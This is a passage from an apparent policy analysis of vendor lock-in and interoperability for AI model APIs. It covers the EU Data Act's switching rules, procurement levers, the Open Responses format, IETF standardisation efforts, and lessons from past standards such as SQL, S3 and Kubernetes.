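A provider could also argue that some features are exempt, because the switching rules don't apply to services offered for testing and for a limited time. Anthropic, for example, might claim this exemption for its stored conversations, which are in beta. That argument would weaken if the beta continued for years and customers relied on it for live products.

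### Amendments still under negotiation

The Commission proposed changes to the Data Act in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The proposal would exempt custom-made services from most switching duties if customers signed the contract before 12 September 2025. It would offer similar relief to smaller providers, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing, but not for rented infrastructure. The ban on switching charges would still apply in both cases.

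The member states' draft would also state expressly that providers may charge early termination penalties in fixed-term contracts, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. The member states agreed their position in October 2026 and then prepared for talks with the European Parliament (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). A draft opinion for the Parliament's legal affairs committee (JURI, 2026) warns that broad exemptions would weaken customers' rights and create a patchwork of switching rules.

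These changes would hardly affect the largest model developers, which sell standard APIs and are not small companies. Some small hosts of open-weight models might benefit. A customer could then have weaker rights against a small host than against OpenAI, but would usually need those rights less, because another host may serve the same model.

### Mandating a common format

The Data Act gives the EU a way to make a format compulsory. The Commission can adopt a legal act recognising a standard for a type of service and list the standard in a public repository. Providers of platforms and applications must then make their services compatible, with at least 12 months to do so. The Act gives preference to standards from European standards bodies, but the Commission may adopt a specification based on existing open ones if that process stalls. If the Act covers model APIs, Anthropic and Google could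 eventually have to accept something like Open Responses.

Requiring every large provider to support a shared API format would remove the leading firms' ability to veto compatibility, which economic theory identifies as the main obstacle. Developers could also be confident that every large provider will accept the same code, so none of them would have to wait for others to adopt the format first.

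The main argument against a mandate is timing. In January 2026 the Commission still had to map existing standards before it could recognise any. Request formats change so quickly that a mandated one could be out of date before it became binding. A mandate based on Open Responses would also turn one competitor's design into law, while leaving hosted tools and reasoning largely to each provider. The benefit is too uncertain to justify a mandate now, but the case would be stronger if the formats stopped changing and large providers still refused to support a common one.

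### Requiring portability without naming a format

Providers that have a duty to export customers' data can still redesign their APIs. The duty also covers stored conversations and files, which a common request format would not move to a new provider. For the insurer, a complete export in documented JSON could be more useful than identical field names, because a coding agent can write a converter in an afternoon but cannot recreate a missing conversation.

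But an export doesn't guarantee that the new provider can use the data. WIK-Consult's *Classification of Data Processing Services for the Purposes of Switching Providers*, written for Germany's regulator, draws on interviews with cloud providers and customers to examine what happens when a customer replaces one service and keeps the rest. This is generally feasible for infrastructure but harder for platforms and especially for applications, which vary more and which customers configure more heavily. The same problem arises when a customer wants to replace only the model, search or memory in an agent that gets all three from one company.

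Start-ups object to the cost of compliance. France Digitale's *Data Act What impact on European SaaS startups and scaleups* (2025) argues that the Act should not cover software companies that operate independently of cloud infrastructure providers. A small company may struggle with legal duties that Microsoft can hand to a large compliance team. However, exempting every small provider would leave customers unprotected when a start-up is failing and they might want to leave quickly. A simple duty to export customers' own records would be easier to justify for small firms than the full set of contract rules.

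### Using public contracts

Governments can also require portability in the products they buy, as the United States did with SQL. A ministry buying an AI agent to process claims could ask for passing results on a published conformance suite, a trial export and a demonstration of the agent running on a second model. Unlike a general law, this requirement affects only companies that want the contract, and the ministry can update it with each purchase.

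Five Dutch regulators recommended in July 2026 that governments and companies give weight to digital autonomy when they buy IT services, and that companies negotiate together more often, according to Analist.nl's *Toezichthouders* (2026). Their joint paper, *De route naar digitale autonomie* (ACM, AFM, AP, DNB and RDI), also calls for products that support switching and limit lock-in. The regulators want to reduce dependence on dominant suppliers from outside Europe, but a buyer could do that by choosing a European provider with a closed format and still be locked in.

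Purchasing rules work only if suppliers want the business enough to change their products. Model developers have a huge private market, so one ministry's demands may achieve little, and the ministry might have to accept a weaker model. Several governments would have more influence if they used the same test and made it harder over time.

### Leaving it to the market

Governments have more reason to wait before choosing a standard format for model APIs than they had for cloud services. Rivals can copy formats, gateways already translate between them, and customers on OpenRouter move to new models within weeks. A government that chose a format today could repeat the mistake of the failed cloud standards, but with a format that companies are legally required to use.

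However, early competition for new customers is weak evidence of how providers will treat established ones. In cloud computing, for example, the ACM found in October 2026 that few Dutch energy suppliers change provider because they fear high costs and disruption, although those that had decided to move were satisfied, according to Analist.nl's *ACM*. If agents come to store years of conversations and working notes, customers of language models could become similarly reluctant to switch before regulators have enough evidence to act.

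Enforcing a right to export stored data is therefore a better first step than choosing a format. Public buyers can test the exports before signing a contract. Regulators could make the right much more useful by stating whether the Data Act covers model APIs sold to businesses and whether an agent's saved notes count as the customer's data.

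## When convergence on a common interface fails

A common format for model APIs could fail in three ways. The first is non-adoption, in which too few providers accept the format and customers go on writing adapters, as they did when the large cloud companies ignored OCCI and CIMI. The second is divergence, in which many providers accept the format but implement it differently, as database vendors did with SQL. The third is shifted lock-in, in which the format works everywhere but customers still depend on something outside it, as when a company can move its Kubernetes containers but not its database.

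A company can tell which problem it has by sending a copy of its program's requests to a rival provider. If the rival rejects the format, the problem is non-adoption. If the rival accepts the requests but ignores a field, or returns tool calls that the program can't read, the problem is divergence. If every request works but the company still can't leave because its agents' history and search tools are with the old provider, lock-in has shifted from the format to that history and those tools.

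Each problem needs its own remedy. Conformance tests reduce divergence, but they give Anthropic no reason to adopt a competitor's format. A right to export stored data doesn't fix malformed tool calls, though it does reduce lock-in that has shifted away from the API format.

### Why providers adopt an interface, or don't

The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises the IETF on the long-term design of the internet, has published two documents on how shared interfaces succeed and decay. The earlier one, *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (RFC 5218; Thaler and Aboba, 2008), draws on eight case studies and defines a successful protocol as one that meets its original goals and that many people use.

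A protocol's early success depended most on whether it met a real need and whether people could deploy it incrementally, so that early adopters benefited before most others had joined. Network address translation, which lets many devices share one internet address, spread easily because an office could install it without asking anyone. Multicast, a way of sending one video stream to many networks at once, needed support from every router along the path and never caught on between networks.

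Open Responses is well suited to incremental deployment because developers can already use it with Claude through a gateway, without Anthropic's help. It also has open code and a free specification, which Thaler and Aboba found could determine which of several otherwise similar rivals succeeded. WAP, an early standard for the web on mobile phones, had neither open code nor a free specification. It also required royalties on two patents, and taking part in its maintenance cost $27,000.

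Technical quality and an open process for maintaining the specification had little effect on early success, but both became important later. The transfer of Open Responses to a foundation is therefore unlikely by itself to persuade many providers to adopt the format, although it may matter a great deal if the format does spread.

Open Responses does worse on incentives. Success comes most easily, according to Thaler and Aboba, when the organisations that have to do the work are also the ones that benefit. A proposal for a formal standard shows how hard this is to arrange for model APIs. In July 2026, two employees of the security company Zscaler posted *A Standard Wire Format for Large Language Model Inference Streaming* (Rosomakho and Pallagatti, 2026) as an individual draft at the IETF. When providers stream an answer, each puts the text in a different place:

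```
OpenAI (Chat Completions)   choices[0].delta.content
Anthropic                   delta.text
Google                      candidates[0].content.parts[0].text
```

The draft would put the text in `delta.text` for every provider, inside an event named `content.delta`. It lists many beneficiaries, including gateways, new providers, auditors and security appliances that inspect traffic. But the established providers would do much of the work and gain the least. The presentation that accompanied the draft, *AI Inference Streaming* (Rosomakho and Pallagatti, 2026), says that each vendor treats its schema as "a product decision". It also says that nobody was working on such a format, although Open Responses had launched six months earlier. A new standard written without reference to an existing one can easily add to the number of formats.

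Model providers also lack an incentive that the internet's early builders had. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Agent Protocols Tech Tree* (2026), an interactive guide, points out that nobody could force people on the early internet to adopt common standards, but anyone who wanted to communicate with the others had to use them. A company that sends requests to Claude, by contrast, needs only Anthropic to understand them.

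Competitors can still agree on a common interface, as MCP shows. Dubach's *MCP vs A2A in 2026* reports that OpenAI added support for Anthropic's protocol to four of its products between March and September 2025. Every new tool server made both companies' models more useful. But a shared request format makes it easier to replace the model itself, which is what both companies sell.

Support for a standard in principle can also be much stronger than willingness to build it. In July 2026 the IETF held a session in Vienna on protocols for communication among agents, a broader subject than request formats. According to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), which are still a draft, participants took these non-binding votes:

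| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Should the IETF form a working group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are you willing to write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Are you willing to implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

More than three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as to implement the result. The 42 who offered to implement it may be a respectable number, since not everyone at such a meeting builds products. But a standard needs implementers, and Thaler and Aboba recommend checking for them when a proposal first comes up.

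If providers don't agree on one format, they would not necessarily each keep their own. Sam Witteveen, a developer quoted by InfoQ (2026), expected the developers of leading open-weight models to support both Open Responses and Anthropic's format. Two widely supported formats would be less tidy than one, but customers could still switch between hosts that support the same format.

It is too early to say whether Open Responses has failed. Thaler and Aboba suggest waiting five to ten years before judging an average protocol, because every protocol begins without implementations or users. For Open Responses, that would mean 2031 at the earliest. Model APIs change so quickly that a fair judgement may be possible sooner, but not within the format's first year.

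### How tolerant servers let a format decay

Many internet engineers learned to "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols* (Thomson and Schinazi, 2023), argues that programs can do harm by accepting input that the specification doesn't allow.

Chat Completions requires a tool call's arguments to be a string, but suppose a bug in a popular agent library makes it return them to the server as a JSON object. One host accepts the object to spare its customers trouble, so the library's developers never see an error and don't fix the bug. A new host that follows the format correctly then rejects the same requests, and its customers complain that their programs worked elsewhere. The new host starts accepting the object too, and later hosts have to do the same, so the mistake becomes an undocumented part of the format.

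Some widely used servers mishandled TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. They dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension, even though the protocol allowed it. Client developers had to learn about the bug and put a non-empty extension last.

Thomson and Schinazi observe that protocols tend to settle in one of two stable states. If most existing programs are strict, a faulty new program fails at once and its developers correct it. If most are tolerant, faulty new programs work, and all the others have to keep tolerating the same faults. Early programs have the most influence because later ones have to work with them. The makers of the first Open Responses servers are therefore setting a level of strictness that may last.

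Strict servers would especially help client developers, who, as Willison noted, have no official tests. A clear error from a server may be the first sign that they have made a mistake. But a host that is the only strict one may lose customers to a tolerant one. Thomson and Schinazi accept that strictness works only when newcomers are likely to encounter it, which may require several implementers to be strict together. They also limit their advice to software that people can update, which includes most programs that call models. The board did not approve the document unanimously, partly because of doubts about how widely the advice applies.

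Open Responses is strict in some places. If a program sets `truncation` to `disabled` and the conversation is too long for the model, the server must return an error instead of silently dropping the oldest messages. The specification also defines an `invalid_request` error that covers unsupported parameters, but it doesn't plainly require servers to return it for every field they can't honour.

Implementations already differ. The specification requires a server that receives a `previous_response_id` to load the earlier exchange, but Databricks does not support the field, according to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI가 AAIF에 기증한 Open Responses* (2026), a Korean summary of the foundation's announcement. Databricks documents the omission, so customers can plan for it, but a program that relies on the field still can't move there unchanged, even though Databricks nominally uses the same format.

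Extensions differ from tolerance because a good extension mechanism sets rules in advance for how a program should handle new elements. Open Responses has such a rule for streaming events, which programs can ignore without losing the response. Chat Completions had no common rule when reasoning models arrived, and hosts invented several names for the same text. Thaler and Aboba describe this as a typical risk of "wild" success, in which people use a protocol far beyond its original purpose and implementers improvise around its limits.

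Maintainers can sometimes bring implementations back into line after they diverge. BGP, the protocol that internet providers use to exchange routes, once required a router to reset its connection after receiving an invalid update. Many implementers thought this too drastic and did something milder. A later standard documented what they did and gave precise rules for each kind of error. The maintainers of Open Responses could do the same by recording how servers handle unsupported fields and then choosing one behaviour for every server.

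### Which conditions matter

The table compares the earlier cases and model APIs on seven conditions that might help a common interface succeed. "Partly" means a condition holds for only part of the interface, some of the vendors or part of the period. The entries are judgements, and someone else could reasonably change several of them.

| Condition | SQL | S3 | Virtual machines | Kubernetes | HTML | WS-* | XMPP | Model APIs |
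|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader gains from compatibility | Partly | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| The interface is small and stable | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| The specification covers behaviour as well as syntax | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Since HTML5 | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Conformance tests carry consequences | Until 1997 | No | No | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
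| Extensions return to the common core | Slowly | No | No | Partly | Slowly | Partly | Partly | Too early |
| No single vendor can change the target | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Value does not depend on stored state | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Result | Adopted, then diverged; lock-in remained | Basic operations widely copied | Not adopted | Adopted; lock-in shifted | Diverged, then largely converged | Lost to plain HTTP in most uses | Adopted, then dropped by Google | Undecided |

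The S3 column covers only the basic operations. The virtual machine column combines Amazon's EC2 with OCCI and CIMI, formal standards that no single vendor controlled.

None of the seven conditions seems necessary for adoption. S3 spread although it lacked five of them. S3 was small and stable, but HTML and Kubernetes also spread, and both are large, changing interfaces. HTML was popular long before anyone specified how browsers should handle faulty pages.

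Adoption seems to depend more on whether others can go ahead without the leader. Rivals copied S3 by studying it, and customers installed Kubernetes on Amazon's machines before Amazon offered it as a service. XMPP users had no such option, because they could reach people on Google's service only through Google's servers. The support of large companies is not enough either, since Microsoft and IBM backed WS-* and most web developers still chose plain HTTP. A common format for model APIs would work much better with the leaders' consent, but hosts can copy a format and gateways can translate it without that consent.

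Specifying how an interface behaves seems close to necessary for preventing divergence. The basic operations of S3, the tested core of Kubernetes and modern HTML all have specified behaviour, and they work in much the same way across vendors. But a specification is not enough on its own. The SQL standard defined what queries meant, and vendors still departed from it, especially in features that the government's tests did not cover. Tests with consequences for vendors that fail them help most when an interface is large. S3's basic operations never needed such tests, because any customer can check that a file comes back unchanged.

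Independence from any one vendor helps less than its prominence in debates about standards suggests. S3 succeeded under Amazon's control, while OCCI and WS-* were independent of any one vendor and did badly. Independence does protect users from sudden changes, such as the checksum that Amazon added to its SDKs in 2025. A clear process for adding extensions to the core also seems helpful but not essential. It matters more for an interface that keeps growing, such as one for agents' requests, than for one that stores and fetches files.

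Shifted lock-in has the most to do with whether customers can take their stored state with them in a usable form, not with whether a provider stores it. HTML is the clearest success here, because a reader can open the same public page in another browser at once. Amazon's S3 does store customers' files, but they can move those files to a compatible rival and use them unchanged. Even that freed few cloud customers, since their files were only one part of what tied them to Amazon.

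For an agent, a conversation history in documented JSON is like a file in S3, but encrypted reasoning is not.

### What a few remembered cases can't prove

These patterns are weak evidence of causes. There are only seven earlier cases, while seven conditions allow 128 combinations even if each is simply present or absent, so many other explanations would fit the cases equally well. The argument that specified behaviour prevents divergence also depends heavily on the entry for S3, which has no formal specification, only Amazon's documentation and a service to compare against. If that counts as "No", specified behaviour no longer looks necessary.

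The cases are also famous, and people remember standards that succeeded or failed in interesting ways. A fairer sample would include the many proposals that attracted no attention. The cases aren't independent, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft each appear in several of them. Anyone who fills in the table already knows how each standard fared, which makes it tempting to judge the failed standards as less clear than the successful ones.

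RFC 5218 has similar weaknesses. Thaler and Aboba describe their cases as a sampling and warn that failed designs may share some of the same success factors. But their study predates language models, so they could not have chosen the factors to fit this debate. A stronger study would take every interface proposed to a few standards bodies in one period, have people rate the conditions without knowing the outcomes, and check adoption ten years later.

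### Whether an early standard would freeze a poor design

The programmer Armin Ronacher doubts that the industry knows enough to standardise yet. In *LLM APIs are a Synchronization Problem* (2025), he argues that a list of messages poorly describes what happens during a conversation. The provider adds text that the customer never sees, hides some reasoning and search results, and keeps cached work on its own machines. The customer and the provider each hold part of the conversation's state, and current APIs give them few ways to keep the parts consistent. He thinks this hidden state is the hardest part of unifying the APIs, because each provider handles it differently.

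Resending the conversation at every turn is also wasteful. If each turn adds k tokens, then after n turns the program has sent this many in total:

k × n × (n + 1) / 2

If a program resends the whole history at every turn, a conversation of 50 turns of 1,000 tokens each requires it to send 1,275,000 tokens instead of 50,000. Caching reduces the processing, but the program still has to send them all. Keeping the history on the server avoids the repetition, but Ronacher found it unclear what would happen if the server lost the state or one side missed an update. He suggests learning from software that synchronises data between devices that are often offline. He doesn't claim to know the right design, but says that formalising the present one could "lock in" its faults. Zechner (2025) disputed Ronacher's case against messages the same day in *Armin is wrong and here's why*, while allowing that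 he might have misunderstood it.

The usual reply is that versions and extensions let a standard improve, and Open Responses offers some evidence for this. Its April 2026 version lets a server keep the latest exchange in the memory of an open WebSocket connection without storing it permanently, so the program sends only what is new. If the server no longer has an unstored exchange, it must return the error `previous_response_not_found`, and the program can start again by sending the full history. This change came three months after the first version and deals with part of Ronacher's complaint. It doesn't remove the hidden state, because providers may still return reasoning that only they can read.

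New versions can add features more easily than they can replace a central idea. If messages and items turned out to be the wrong basis for agents, the maintainers would need a new format, and developers would have to support both for years, as many now do with Chat Completions and Responses. RFC 5218 found that technically inferior designs often succeed, so a poor format could spread widely before its faults caused serious problems.

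Some participants in the IETF session favoured waiting. One suggested that what people call fragmentation could be early experimentation, and another wanted to wait for a working proof of concept and then fill the gaps. But in the meantime developers keep writing code for the existing formats, which makes any later change harder. Thomson and Schinazi also consider an imperfect protocol in use far more valuable than a perfect specification.

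Language models may make it easier to manage without a common interface while waiting for one. *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) argues that agents make interoperability much cheaper because they can work with unfamiliar interfaces and even operate websites that have no API. Such an agent can probably also write an adapter between two documented request formats. But it can't decrypt another provider's reasoning, and an adapter written in an hour may contain unnoticed errors that conformance tests are designed to catch.

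A sensible compromise is to standardise the settled parts now, such as messages, customer-run tools and errors, and leave memory and hosted tools open to experiment. But these unsettled parts are also where customers are becoming most dependent on their providers. In February 2026, Harvard Library Innovation Lab still listed "Interoperable Memory" among technologies that did not exist but might make sense one day. A standard that is more cautious about such features is less likely to freeze a bad design, but it leaves more lock-in in place.
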